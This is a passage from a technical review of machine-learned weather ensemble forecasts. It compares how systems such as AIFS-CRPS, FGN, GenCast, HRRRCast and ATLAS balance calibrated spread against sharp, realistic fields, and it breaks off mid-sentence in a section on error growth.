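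In early versions of AIFS-CRPS, spurious fine detail grew with lead time and spread to larger scales, making the contour lines of 500 hPa height wiggly. The model added each predicted change to the previous state. To move a weather feature, the change had to cancel it exactly at its old position, and any error left a trace. ECMWF's first remedy was to smooth the previous state to a grid of about 2.5 degrees before adding the change. This kept the spectra stable, but a little excess detail remained.

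Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS from the same single-step model, one with the original loss and one with the multi-scale loss. The two versions scored almost identically in daily eight-member forecasts for 2019, but the multi-scale version had a more realistic amount of fine detail, especially in 500 hPa height. It still didn't match the analysis at the smallest scales, and the developers suggest splitting the maps into more than two parts might help.

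The equal scores are to be expected if the objection is right, since a pointwise score depends little on how the details fit together. The test also interpolated all maps to a 1.5-degree grid before scoring them, which would hide many fine-scale differences.

Version 2 of AIFS ENS, operational since May 2026, uses the multi-scale loss and no longer smooths the previous state. Clare and colleagues report fewer artefacts, though other changes in this version, such as a constraint that prevents negative rainfall, may have contributed.

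The accuracy of the two versions is hard to compare because ECMWF changed its analyses on the same day. In ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, version 2 seems worse than version 1 in some respects when each starts from the analyses of its own time. The same thing happened with the deterministic AIFS, but its new version was clearly better once both versions started from the new analyses and were scored against them.

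### Artefacts that remain

Lang and Magnusson list several faults in the first version of AIFS ENS:

- odd values of sea-level pressure and low-level temperature near mountains
- occasional false cold spells after day 7, at high altitudes and around the Red Sea
- traces of rain or snow in deserts, usually less than 0.1 millimetres in six hours
- blocky cloud maps

Version 2 reduces the spurious rain in particular. ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, also warns of unexplained gaps in plots of tropical cyclones.

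FGN's maps sometimes contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh. It is most visible in high-altitude humidity, which has little weight in the loss. Smoother variables, such as 500 hPa geopotential, have a spectral spike at a wavelength of about 100 kilometres, but it is far too weak to see on a map. Alet and colleagues suspect that the noise vector, at 32 random numbers, may be slightly too short, so that neighbouring points vary together more than they should. A longer vector might remove the pattern, but it would also loosen the constraint that they believe keeps the maps coherent.

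In versions of FGN trained only on single steps, artefacts dominated roughly one forecast in a thousand by day 15. Alet and colleagues found no such cases in the final model, which was trained on rollouts. During development, one of its four networks produced some unstable forecasts, but the team noticed the problem in the average power spectra for 2022 and replaced that network with one trained from different initial weights.

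## How well spread matches error in current systems

Training by diffusion or on the CRPS favors ensembles with the right spread, and the best learned ensembles now have close to the right spread beyond the first few days. The largest mismatches occur near the start of a forecast, high in the atmosphere and at weather stations.

### Ratios by system and lead time

Two of the ensembles in the table below were made by adding noise to deterministic models. Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used WXFormer, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*. Almeida and colleagues used Aardvark Weather, an end-to-end model that needs only observations as input. Most teams published their spread-skill ratios as graphs, so the table describes those ratios in words.

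| Ensemble and test year | Starting states | Scored against | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, 2019 | ERA5 with small perturbations | ERA5 | Above 1 at first, close to 1 from day 2 or 3 |
| FGN, 2023 | One ECMWF analysis | ECMWF analyses | Close to 1 throughout |
| AIFS-CRPS, 2024 | Perturbed states from IFS ENS | ECMWF analyses | Above 1 for several variables outside the tropics |
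| WXFormer with noise, 2022 | One ERA5 state | ERA5 | Below 1 at 6 hours, about 1 by days 5 to 10 |
| End-to-end ensemble, 2018 | Observations | ERA5 | 0.60 at the start, 1.03 at day 1, 0.93 at day 10 |
| IFS ENS, 2018 | Its own perturbed states | ERA5 | 1.24 at day 1, just above 1 later |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different years and reference data. For example, Price and colleagues scored IFS ENS against ECMWF's analyses for 2019 and found somewhat too little spread in 2-metre temperature, but its day-1 ratio against ERA5 in 2018 was 1.97. Scoring against a different analysis normally lowers the ratio, so the change of reference doesn't explain a value that high.

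GenCast's rank histograms were very flat from somewhere between day 1 and day 3 onward, and in most cases flatter than those of IFS ENS. In the same test, a GraphCast ensemble run from perturbed starting states had U-shaped histograms and too little spread for almost every variable and lead time.

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with an adapted version of GenCast. The adapted version was slightly less well calibrated than the original GenCast, and slightly less well calibrated than FGN over the first five to seven days.

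In the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had noticeably less spread than IFS ENS after the first few days. Lang and colleagues found that its ensemble mean also had much smaller errors there, so the smaller spread was at least partly appropriate. AIFS-CRPS also had less spread than IFS ENS for most surface variables, though not for 2-metre temperature in the northern mid-latitudes.

### Noise at three scales

WXFormer's decoder builds its forecast map in stages, from coarse to fine. Schreck and colleagues added noise at three of these stages, where the grid spacing is roughly 800, 400 and 200 kilometres. Each added layer, called a stochastic decomposition layer, changes the network's internal values F to

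F + α · R · S · M

Here R is random noise, drawn separately at every grid point. S sets a random strength for each internal channel, M is a learned weight for each channel, and α is fixed at 0.235. The team then fine-tuned the whole model on the almost fair CRPS with ten members, which took less than 2% of the computing used in the original training.

At 6 hours the ensemble had too little spread, and its rank histograms were U-shaped. The ratio of spread to error approached 1 by days 5 to 10, and the histograms flattened towards days 10 to 15. But in the upper troposphere and above, the spread stayed too small for the full 15 days. Schreck and colleagues attribute this to the model having only 16 vertical levels, concentrated in the lower atmosphere.

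### Starting every member from one state

FGN and the WXFormer ensemble start all their members from the same analysis, so they have no spread at the starting time. Because the analysis differs from the real atmosphere, both are overconfident at first. Whether a test detects this depends on what it uses as the truth.

Suppose the analysis has an error variance of 1, the atmosphere doubles this variance every day, and events too small for the grid add another 1 a day. The best one-day forecast then has an error variance of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. New observations bring the error variance of the next day's analysis back down to 1. If the analyses make the best possible use of the observations, the difference between the new analysis and that forecast has a variance of 3 − 1 = 2. A model trained to predict each analysis from the previous day's therefore learns to produce a variance of 2.

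The table gives the spread-skill ratios of a large ensemble from this model.

| Lead time | One starting state, scored against the atmosphere | One starting state, scored against analyses | Perturbed starting states, scored against the atmosphere | Perturbed starting states, scored against analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 1 day | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 2 days | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
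| 5 days | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.23 |

When all ensemble members start from the same state, the spread is too small for the first few days and then recovers, but testing against analyses doesn't reveal this early deficit. Price and colleagues make the same point about the standard practice of using a single analysis as the truth. Under this practice, an ensemble with no spread gets the best possible score as the lead time approaches zero.

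Going by this example, then, a well-trained model scored against the analyses it starts from should have a ratio of about 1 at every lead time, as FGN does. That ratio doesn't show that FGN has enough spread on day 1 to match its error against the real atmosphere.

The WXFormer result needs another explanation. That ensemble started from ERA5 and had too little spread even when measured against ERA5, so its noise must have been too weak in the first hours. This may be because the finest noise enters at a scale of 200 kilometres, while smaller features account for much of the error at 6 hours.

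### When perturbed starting states count uncertainty twice

In the example, the model's learned variance of 2 already includes part of the analysis error, since new events contribute only 1. Starting the members from perturbed states adds the analysis error again, which makes the ensemble about 20% too broad by day 2. It stays that way until errors stop growing in proportion to their size.

A deterministic model doesn't have this problem, because it adds no uncertainty of its own. A noisy model could also avoid it if it were trained on perturbed starting states, since it would then learn to add only the spread that those states don't already produce.

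AIFS-CRPS ensembles seem to include some uncertainty twice. In training, all members started from the same ERA5 state, but the forecasts start from the perturbed states of IFS ENS. Lang and colleagues think the excess spread in 500 hPa height probably comes from the singular vectors in those states, which AIFS-CRPS probably doesn't need because its errors are smaller. In their first tests, changing the size of the perturbations improved the match between spread and error. They had not yet trained the model with perturbed states, and noted a risk in doing so because such states can have different properties from an ordinary analysis.

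GenCast benefited from perturbed initial conditions, although it too was trained on unperturbed ones. The perturbations included no singular vectors. When Price and colleagues removed the perturbations, the ratio of spread to error was closer to 1 for the first step or two, but the ensemble then had somewhat too little spread. The CRPS hardly changed. GenCast's own noise was apparently a little too weak, and the perturbations added the missing spread.

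Adding smooth random fields to GenCast's starting states reduced its skill, except with the weakest fields. The same fields improved the ensemble from GraphCast, which is deterministic.

### Separating observation uncertainty from model uncertainty

Aardvark Weather has three parts. An encoder turns satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements into a starting state on a 1.5-degree grid, a processor advances that state one day at a time, and a decoder produces forecasts for weather stations. Almeida and colleagues added learned noise to the encoder to represent uncertainty from the observations. To represent uncertainty in the model, they used dropout, which switches off a random 5% of the processor's internal units at every step.

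Each ensemble combines 7 draws of encoder noise with 7 dropout rollouts per draw, for 49 members in 7 groups. Members of a group share a starting state, so the variance within groups, W, comes from dropout alone. The variance of the group means, B, comes mostly from the encoder, but it also contains some dropout noise, because seven members are too few to average it away. Subtracting that part gives

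encoder variance = B − W/7

At day 1, dropout supplied 87% of the total variance and the encoder 13%. Without the correction, the encoder's share would have appeared to be about 25% (13% + 87%/7), nearly twice as much. By day 10, the encoder's share had fallen to 4%.

At the starting time, when all the spread comes from the encoder, the ratio of spread to error ranged from 0.43 for 500 hPa geopotential to 0.68 for north–south wind at 10 metres. One day later it ranged from 0.91 for 2-metre temperature to 1.10 for sea-level pressure, and over ten days it averaged 0.96. The team made no adjustments after training to get these ratios.

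The forecasts were well calibrated but less accurate than those of IFS ENS. Their CRPS was 71% worse at day 1 and 9–17% worse at day 10.

The jump in the ratio between the start and day 1 suggests that dropout makes up for uncertainty missing from the starting states. A control experiment supports this. When the team fine-tuned a processor on starting states without noise, dropout produced less spread, and the encoder's share at day 1 rose from 14% to 25%. The encoder's share is therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty that comes from observations.

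Another test withheld data from IASI, an infrared satellite instrument that is the model's most influential source of observations. The encoder variance rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the dropout variance changed by no more than about 10%. This is good evidence that the two parts of the variance respond to different things. But the total variance changed by only −3% to +4%, and a forecast made without these data should usually be more uncertain. If the forecast's errors grew by more than that, the ensemble became overconfident.

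At weather stations, the ensemble spread was too small at every lead time, with spread-to-error ratios of 0.84–0.93 for temperature and 0.80–0.97 for wind speed. Temperature spread was too small almost worldwide, most clearly over land. The decoder adds no randomness, so the ensemble can't represent uncertainty about local effects around a station. Instrument errors would also lower these ratios.

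### Extremes and tropical cyclones

Ordinary days dominate an average ratio, so it can be close to 1 even if the ensemble gives extreme events the wrong probabilities. Many tests of extremes use relative economic value instead. It assumes a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. If E is the user's average expense, then

value = (E_climatology − E_forecast) / (E_climatology − E_perfect)

A forecast no more useful than climatology has a value of 0, and a perfect one has a value of 1.

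Price and colleagues tested forecasts of heat above the 99.99th percentile for each place, a level reached about once in seven years. For a user whose protection costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, GenCast's one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of those from IFS ENS. However, the calculation assumes that users act at whatever forecast probability gives them the highest value. An ensemble that always gave half the correct probability would score the same as one that gave the correct probability, so the measure shows how useful the forecasts could be but doesn't test their calibration.

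The Brier score evaluates forecast probabilities as issued. GenCast's Brier scores were significantly better than those of IFS ENS for extreme heat, cold and wind, but the difference was not always significant for extremely low pressure.

Almeida and colleagues also treated forecast probabilities as calibrated, assuming that users act when the probability is at least C/L. Their events were much less extreme: the warmest and coldest 10% of temperatures and the strongest and weakest 10% of winds. For station temperatures, the ensemble's highest value was about 0.7 at day 1 and 0.26 at day 10, compared with 0.47 and 0.05 for the deterministic Aardvark. The ensemble's forecasts of strong winds at stations had no value from day 7 onwards.

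For tropical cyclones, Price and colleagues calculated the forecast probability as the share of ensemble members with a storm centre in a given one-degree cell. If preparing costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, GenCast's forecasts were 11% more valuable than IFS ENS's at day 1, 38% more at day 3 and 106% more at day 5. A fifty-member ensemble can't give a probability between 0 and 2%, so at this cost a storm in one member is enough to justify preparing.

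Each system was scored on the storms in its own reference data, and the tracking program found 23% more storms in ECMWF's analyses than in ERA5. Scoring both systems on ECMWF's storms reduced GenCast's advantage, but GenCast was still significantly better for low-cost precautions three to five days ahead. Alet and colleagues found that FGN's track probabilities had more value than GenCast's at lead times of up to five days.

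These are ensemble tests, but they cover only where storms go. Most evidence on intensity comes from single forecasts.

### Record-breaking weather

The best-known negative result also concerns single forecasts. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast with three deterministic learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. They forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, they did worse when records were broken by larger margins.

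In a presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier studies. Learned models had smaller errors in cyclone track but larger errors in intensity. They forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than the physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

A test restricted to record days puts smooth forecasts at a disadvantage. If a realistic forecast's anomalies correlate with the real ones at 0.9, then on days when the temperature is 12 degrees above normal, it predicts 10.8 degrees above normal on average. Multiplying its anomalies by 0.9 minimizes its squared error over all days, but lowers the average prediction on those hot days to 9.7 degrees above normal.

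Smoothing probably explains only part of the gap between learned and physics-based forecasts, since Carbon Brief reports that the gap was widest at short lead times, when smoothing is weakest. The networks may also have trouble predicting values outside the range of their training data.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) responds to the study by comparing ensembles. The raw IFS ensemble, with no statistical correction, missed heat records entirely much more often than the learned ensembles did. The learned ensembles also predicted the records' intensity better and had better probabilistic scores. The scores matter because a wide enough ensemble would include almost any record. The two papers don't contradict each other, because deterministic learned models can do worse on records than a single physics-based forecast while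 learned ensembles do better on heat records than the raw physics-based ensemble.

### Recalibrating a finished forecast

Forecasters can also correct an ensemble after running it. A standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which the study of heat records includes in its comparison. For temperature, EMOS usually replaces the members with a normal distribution that has

mean = a + b · (ensemble mean)

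variance = c + d · (ensemble variance)

EMOS corrects bias and spread at one place by fitting four coefficients to past forecasts and observations. Like the statistical methods that Bülte and colleagues tested, it treats each place separately, so its corrected values still have to be linked into maps.

Ensemble copula coupling, a common method, links the corrected distributions for different places by keeping the members' original rank order in each place. Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees in one town and 10, 13 and 11 in another, and the corrected distributions give 17, 20 and 23 for the first town and 9, 12 and 15 for the second. The first member was lowest in both towns, so it gets 17 and 9. The second gets 20 and 15, and the third gets 23 and 12.

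Stretching the differences between ensemble members preserves the original correlations between places, including any that were wrong. It can also harm calibration over larger areas. Suppose the temperature uncertainty at each point has a variance of 9, of which 4 comes from large weather systems and 5 from local effects that average out over a region. An ensemble that represents only the large systems has a standard deviation of 2 at each point instead of 3. Stretching the differences by a factor of 1.5 corrects the spread at every point, but it also raises the standard deviation of the regional average from the correct value of 2 to 3.

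Another option is to train the correction into the model. When Almeida and colleagues retrained all of Aardvark's parts together on station temperatures, the spread-skill ratio rose from 0.69–0.81 to 0.84–0.93. But they trained separate versions for temperature and wind, so the members of one forecast don't correspond to the members of the other. A user who needs the joint probability of cold and strong wind would have to link them by some other method.

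Schreck and colleagues adjust spread inside the network by multiplying the stored random inputs by a factor β. They then rerun the network with the scaled noise, so the model still generates every map. They tested this on 20-member forecasts of a January 2022 winter storm, 4.5 days ahead. The spread grew roughly in proportion to β for values up to about 1.5, and stayed concentrated around the storm, the fronts and the jet stream.

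The spread-skill ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every β from 0.75 to 3, although the CRPS got worse when β exceeded 1.5. The error of the ensemble mean grew along with the spread, so a forecaster who tuned β by the ratio alone could have chosen a much worse ensemble.

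## The trade-off between sharp fields and calibrated spread

Some learned ensembles have realistic maps but too little spread, and others have nearly the right spread but speckled or blurred maps. In principle, a model can have both realistic maps and the right spread. If it drew every member from the true distribution of the coming weather, given the starting state, the actual weather on each date would be one more draw from the same distribution. Spread would then match error, and over many dates the members would have the same power spectra, fronts and storm sizes as real weather.

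### When sharp members are also calibrated

For a single quantity, such as the temperature at one place or one wave in a map, a little algebra links the two properties. Let V be the variance of the real anomalies, M the variance of the ensemble mean's anomalies, and C the covariance between the ensemble mean and the outcome. Assume a large ensemble with no overall bias. Each member is the ensemble mean plus a deviation from it, so its variance is M + spread². If members vary as much as real weather does, this equals V, and

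spread² = V − M

The average squared error of the ensemble mean is

error² = V + M − 2C

Subtracting the spread from the error leaves

error² − spread² = 2(M − C)

The difference is zero if the ensemble mean's anomalies are the right size, so that, for example, outcomes average 4 degrees above normal when the ensemble mean is 4 degrees above normal. Members with realistic variability then have the right spread. If the ensemble mean's anomalies are too large, M is larger than C, and sharp members have too little spread.

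Suppose V is 1, M is 0.6 and C is 0.45, so outcomes average only three quarters of the anomaly that the ensemble mean predicts. Sharp members then have a squared spread of 0.4 and a squared error of 0.7, which gives a spread-skill ratio of 0.76. Adding noise until the spread matches the error would raise each member's variance to 1.3, which is 30% too high. Sharpness and calibrated spread conflict here only because the ensemble mean's anomalies are too large. Shrinking them by a quarter lowers M to 0.34 and the squared error to 0.66. Members with a realistic variance of 1 then also have a squared spread of 0.66.

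Limited training data can make the ensemble mean too confident, because a network may mistake coincidences in the data for real relationships. The loss can also cause problems if it sums the CRPS at individual points, because incoherent maps can then score as well as coherent ones (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*).

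Diffusion training also scores each point separately, but the model can still recover the joint distribution because it generates a forecast in many small steps. At each step, the denoiser's estimate for one location depends on the noisy values everywhere else, so the values at all locations converge to one consistent outcome.

The fair CRPS removes the bias towards too little spread that comes from small training ensembles, but it penalises small errors in spread only weakly. In the normal-distribution example, an ensemble with 10% too little spread has a fair CRPS only 0.3% worse than the best possible, and one with 20% too little is 1.1% worse. Training could therefore easily stop while the spread is still too small.

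### HRRRCast

The clearest apparent trade-off is in storm forecasting. HRRRCast, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and partner institutes, forecasts weather over the contiguous United States on a 3-kilometre grid. It was trained on nearly nine years of analyses from NOAA's physics-based High-Resolution Rapid Refresh model (HRRR), and it generates its ensemble by diffusion.

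Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, compared this ensemble with one from a separate model that followed FGN's recipe and was trained on the CRPS. The table gives the ratio of spread to error for ten-member ensembles.

| Variables and lead times | Diffusion | CRPS training |
|---|---|---|
| Most variables, at most lead times | Below 1 | Closer to 1 |
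| Radar reflectivity | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Hourly precipitation | Below 1 | Below 1 |

Carpenter and colleagues define the ratio without correcting for ensemble size, so a perfectly calibrated ten-member ensemble would score 0.95. The missing correction could explain a small part of the shortfall in both models.

They kept diffusion because they think it preserves sharper and more coherent storms. They report no measurements of storm structure for the CRPS-trained model, so the comparison is much stronger evidence of a difference in calibration than of a difference in sharpness.

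Their other tests also show that sharp storms aren't necessarily realistic. They used a reflectivity threshold to pick out intense storms, then compared the storms' average size in forecasts and radar observations. HRRRCast broke storms into too many pieces. Among storms of at least 144 square kilometres, the average observed storm was often 1.3 to 2 times as large as the average HRRRCast storm. The physics-based HRRR produced storms that were too large and too few. HRRRCast generally put storms closer to their true positions than the HRRR did.

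Diffusion may not be the only reason for HRRRCast's narrow spread. All its members start from the same state and take a forecast from NOAA's global model as input at every step. For the first 12 hours, this input is identical for every member. After that, the developers shift its timing by different amounts to keep the members from becoming too alike. An ensemble that takes its large-scale weather from one shared forecast will tend to be too narrow, whatever its training method.

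Too little spread also did less harm than the spread-to-error ratio implies. From late July to early October 2026, Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast with HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physics-based models. For three-hour precipitation, HRRRCast's spread was far smaller than its error, while HREF's was larger than its error at every lead time. HRRRCast nevertheless had a 9% lower RMSE and a better CRPS.

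HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain, but HRRRCast's were more reliable for more than 25.4 millimetres in three hours. When HRRRCast gave its highest probabilities for such heavy rain, that much rain fell about 39% of the time, compared with 16% for HREF. Both ensembles were overconfident, and HREF was more so even though it had the larger average spread.

### Three training methods on one design

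Kossaifi and colleagues tested whether the training method matters when most of the design stays the same. Their model, NVIDIA's ATLAS, reduces the weather maps from a 0.25-degree grid to a one-degree grid. A large transformer then samples the change over the next six hours on that grid, and a second network restores the fine detail, using the previous full-resolution map as a guide.

They trained three versions of the transformer, one by diffusion, one on the CRPS, and one with stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion that starts its random path from the current weather instead of from pure noise. They compared 56-member ensembles with GenCast and IFS ENS on 28 start dates in 2020. All three versions clearly beat IFS ENS for most variables.

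| Version of ATLAS | Skill compared with GenCast | Seconds per six-hour step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | Better for about seven days, then similar | 94 |
| Diffusion | Similar, but worse for 500 hPa geopotential | 88 |
| CRPS | Worse for two days, better around days 8 to 10 | 3.3 |

At these speeds, one member of a 15-day forecast takes about an hour and a half with either of the slower methods and just over three minutes with the CRPS version.

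The CRPS version had the least spread relative to its error, the reverse of HRRRCast's result. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that, during training, the part of the CRPS that pulls members towards the observation dominates the part that pushes them apart. The CRPS penalises slightly narrow ensembles only weakly, which fits this explanation, but the same reasoning would apply to FGN, whose spread is close to right.

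The three versions differed in more than their training method. The CRPS version had 3.3 billion weights in its transformer, compared with 2.4 billion in the others, and trained for twice as long. Both differences make overfitting more likely, and overfitting reduces spread. The CRPS version's loss also included a second CRPS for the strength of each wave in the map. The experiment shows that all three methods can produce skilful forecasts, but because of these differences it can't show that CRPS training inherently gives too little spread.

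In forecasts of Storm Dennis, which struck the British Isles in February 2020, the power spectra of two members of the interpolant version showed realistic wind variance down to wavelengths of about 200 kilometres and slightly too little below that. The deficit didn't grow between day 2 and day 5. A one-degree grid can't represent waves much shorter than 200 kilometres, so the missing variance probably comes from the detail-restoring network. All three versions share this network, which is deterministic and trained on absolute error, a loss that favours smooth output.

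### Combining diffusion with the CRPS

A training method can also draw on both approaches. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, start from an ordinary CRPS-trained model and give it an extra input during training, a noisy version of the future state it has to predict. For a future state X, random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, this input is

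X_t = (1 − t) · X + t · ε

The network receives the starting weather, X_t, t, and the random numbers that make its members differ. It produces two forecasts of X, and the loss is their fair CRPS. When t is small, X_t is close to X, so the task is easy. When t is 1, X_t is only noise and the task is ordinary forecasting, so standard CRPS training is the special case in which t is always 1.

This network returns a sample rather than the average that an ordinary denoiser returns, so it can forecast in a single pass with t set to 1. If it had learned every distribution exactly, a single pass would give the same ensemble as many passes.

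The easier tasks seem to help mainly by limiting overfitting. In tests with direct forecasts on a coarse grid, standard CRPS training worked well for 12 hours and one day ahead. For three and five days ahead, the score on new dates improved and then worsened, while the training score kept improving. In the three-day forecasts, the spread-skill ratio fell well below 1 over the same period, as expected if the ensemble mean is becoming too confident.

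Park and colleagues then varied the range of noise levels. The table shows the effect on three-day forecasts from a network with FourCastNet 3's design.

| Values of t in training | Change in CRPS from standard training |
|---|---|
| 1 only | −0.5% |
| 0.75 to 1 | −3.2% |
| 0.5 to 1 | −5.5% |
| 0.25 to 1 | −7.0% |
| 0 to 1 | −8.1% |

Each model was scored at its best point in training, so stopping the standard model earlier would not have closed the gap. The full range of t also kept the spread-skill ratio closer to 1, though still below it. With 12-hour steps, where overfitting was not a problem, CRPS improved by less than 1%.

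The team compared the method with standard training in two existing designs on a 1.5-degree grid. They trained MOSAIC, the model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, from scratch with 24-hour steps. They changed U-Cast, which has 12-hour steps, only in a short fine-tuning stage. Over ten days, the new method had a better CRPS for 93.7% of the 840 combinations of variable, level and lead time with MOSAIC, and for 82.0% of the 1,680 with U-Cast.

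The gains were consistent but small. For 500 hPa geopotential, MOSAIC's CRPS improved by 3.5% at day 1 and 1.3% at day 10, and U-Cast's by 0.2% at day 10. Spread-skill ratios moved towards 1 in both models. Days with more spread also tended to have errors closer to that spread, which a good average ratio alone does not guarantee.

MOSAIC also forecast better from unfamiliar starting states after the new training. When the team started it from ECMWF's operational analyses without fine-tuning and scored it against those analyses, it beat IFS ENS in 87% of 190 comparisons, compared with 58% for the version with standard training.

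Park and colleagues report no power spectra, so the effect on field sharpness is unknown. There is no strong reason to expect an effect, because in a single pass with t at 1, the network faces the same task as a standard model and its loss still scores each point separately. Taking more steps could in principle improve the maps, because the network would then determine the values at different places jointly, as diffusion does. MOSAIC beat its standard version in 803 of the 840 combinations with two passes, compared with 787 with one, but this comparison also scores each point separately.

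### ECMWF's two ensembles

In 2024, ECMWF built two versions of its learned ensemble, one for each approach, with the same basic network. The diffusion version, AIFS-Diffusion, took 12-hour steps, each with 20 rounds of denoising. Alexe and colleagues compared eight-member ensembles from the two versions on a one-degree grid over three months of 2019. They describe both as well calibrated, with realistic variability and a similar level of detail at short and long lead times.

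The two models also took similar amounts of compute to train. The diffusion model needed many more updates, but each update involved only one forecast, compared with four for AIFS-CRPS. Producing forecasts took much more compute with diffusion, although a 15-day ensemble member still took only about 2.5 minutes on one GPU.

ECMWF first chose the diffusion model and ran it experimentally twice a day with 51 members. It planned to run AIFS-CRPS alongside it so that its analysts could compare the two in daily use. A year later, ECMWF made AIFS-CRPS operational instead. The 2024 article predates that decision and so doesn't explain it, but its results make better calibration an unlikely reason. The amount of computation is a more plausible reason, since the operational grid has more than ten times as many points and diffusion multiplies the work at every step. AIFS-CRPS is also easy to train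 on rollouts of several days and gives users a map every six hours instead of every twelve.

### A radar ensemble with less than half the right spread

Nowcasts, which forecast rain over the next hour or two, are an extreme case. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first estimates how existing rain will move, then generates detailed radar maps from random noise in four steps. In tests on US storms, the spread-to-error ratio of its 16-member ensemble was about 0.43 at every lead time up to 100 minutes. Its rank histogram was U-shaped, and observed rain was especially often heavier than in any member.

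The errors of single members confirm how similar the members are. One member's mean squared error was only 16% higher than that of a map combining all 16. In a calibrated ensemble of this size, a member's mean squared error would be 88% higher than that of the plain mean. The combined map is not a plain mean, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but this can't explain such a large gap.

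Nagashima and colleagues say that radar ensembles commonly trade calibration for sharpness, but their results suggest that this ensemble has too little of both. At the two highest rain thresholds, heavy rain in a single member covered only 35% and 20% of the area it covered in the observations. For AlphaPre, a leading deterministic model, the figures were 23% and 10%. The members are therefore sharper than the usual blurred forecast but less sharp than real rain.

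The small number of sampling steps probably accounts for part of the problem. The network learns each jump from more noise to less by minimising squared error, so each jump includes some averaging. For a normal distribution with the same variance as the noise, a perfectly trained network with evenly spaced steps would keep the following share of the correct spread:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
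| Share of the correct spread | 0% | 50% | 72% | 85% |

Real radar maps are not normally distributed, so these figures only illustrate the effect. In the team's experiments, going from one step to eight improved the detection of heavy rain and raised the squared error, which is consistent with less averaging. More steps might therefore improve both sharpness and spread, but the team did not measure spread at different numbers of steps.

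### What different users need

A forecaster who warns of severe storms needs maps that show where storms are and how they are organised. The radar study compares three ways to turn an ensemble into such a map. The score in the table is the critical success index, which is the number of correctly forecast heavy-rain points divided by the number of points with heavy rain in the forecast, the observations or both.

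| Map | Critical success index | Observed heavy rain detected | Heavy-rain forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.170 | 20% | 43% |
| Plain mean of 16 members | 0.161 | 17% | 29% |
| Probability-matched mean | 0.189 | 21% | 39% |

The probability-matched mean takes the positions of rain from the plain ensemble mean and the amounts from all the members. It detects heavy rain most often, while the plain mean gives the fewest false alarms. Neither mean is a possible state of the atmosphere, so a forecaster who wants to see how a line of storms might develop has to look at individual members.

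Someone who manages a single site, such as a fruit grower worried about frost, needs only reliable probabilities for that place. Scores at weather stations measure this well, but they measure almost nothing about the forecast between stations. *Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that refines HRRR forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind to a 100-metre grid. The model trains only on station readings, using the fair CRPS with a two-member ensemble. Averaging its forecasts back to 3 kilometres barely changed the error at stations but removed much of the fine structure in wind and temperature.

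Two changes made Vernier's maps more realistic but had small drawbacks. Without an extra term in the loss, the outlines of farm fields appeared in the wind maps. The term removed them but made wind forecasts at stations slightly worse. To cover large regions without visible seams, Shah and colleagues draw each member's noise once for the whole region instead of separately for each tile. This slightly reduced the spread and hardly changed the scores at stations. Both changes would matter to a fire crew that needs the wind across a whole hillside, but not to a grower.

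Users of area totals or averages, such as electricity grid operators, need ensemble members whose errors are correctly correlated across the area. In the earlier temperature example, large weather systems contribute a variance of 4, and local effects, which average out over a region, contribute 5. The table compares the standard deviations of three flawed ensembles with the correct values.

| Ensemble | Spread at one point | Spread of the regional average |
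|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 3 | 2 |
| Smooth members without local effects | 2 | 2 |
| Detailed members that agree too closely on large systems | 2.4 | 1 |
| Independent noise at every point | 3 | 0 |

In the detailed ensemble, the large systems contribute a variance of 1 instead of 4. Its maps look the most realistic of the three, and its spread at single points is better than the smooth ensemble's. But a grid operator planning for regional demand would do better with the smooth ensemble, because the detailed one has only half the spread it should have for the regional average.

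## How small initial differences grow in learned models

Some of the uncertainty about next week's large weather systems comes from uncertainty about today's clouds. Learned models do not seem to reproduce this growth of errors from small scales to large ones, even though their best ensembles have about the right spread.

### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

In ordinary chaos, small differences double in a fixed time, whatever their size. With a doubling time T, a difference d grows to a size E after

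t = T · log₂(E / d)

Each halving of d lengthens the forecast by T, so an accurate enough starting state would allow forecasts of any length. Edward Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963, the best-known example of chaos, behaves this way.

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that errors in the smallest motions could spread to larger and larger ones and reach the largest in about two weeks. The butterfly effect, in the strict sense, means that smaller initial differences grow faster at first, so predictability has a finite limit. Many people also use the name for ordinary chaos.

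A geometric series shows where the limit comes from. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from motions 5,000 kilometres across to motions twice that size, and that each step further down in size takes only 0.63 times as long, as in one common type of turbulence. An error that starts at an infinitely small scale then needs

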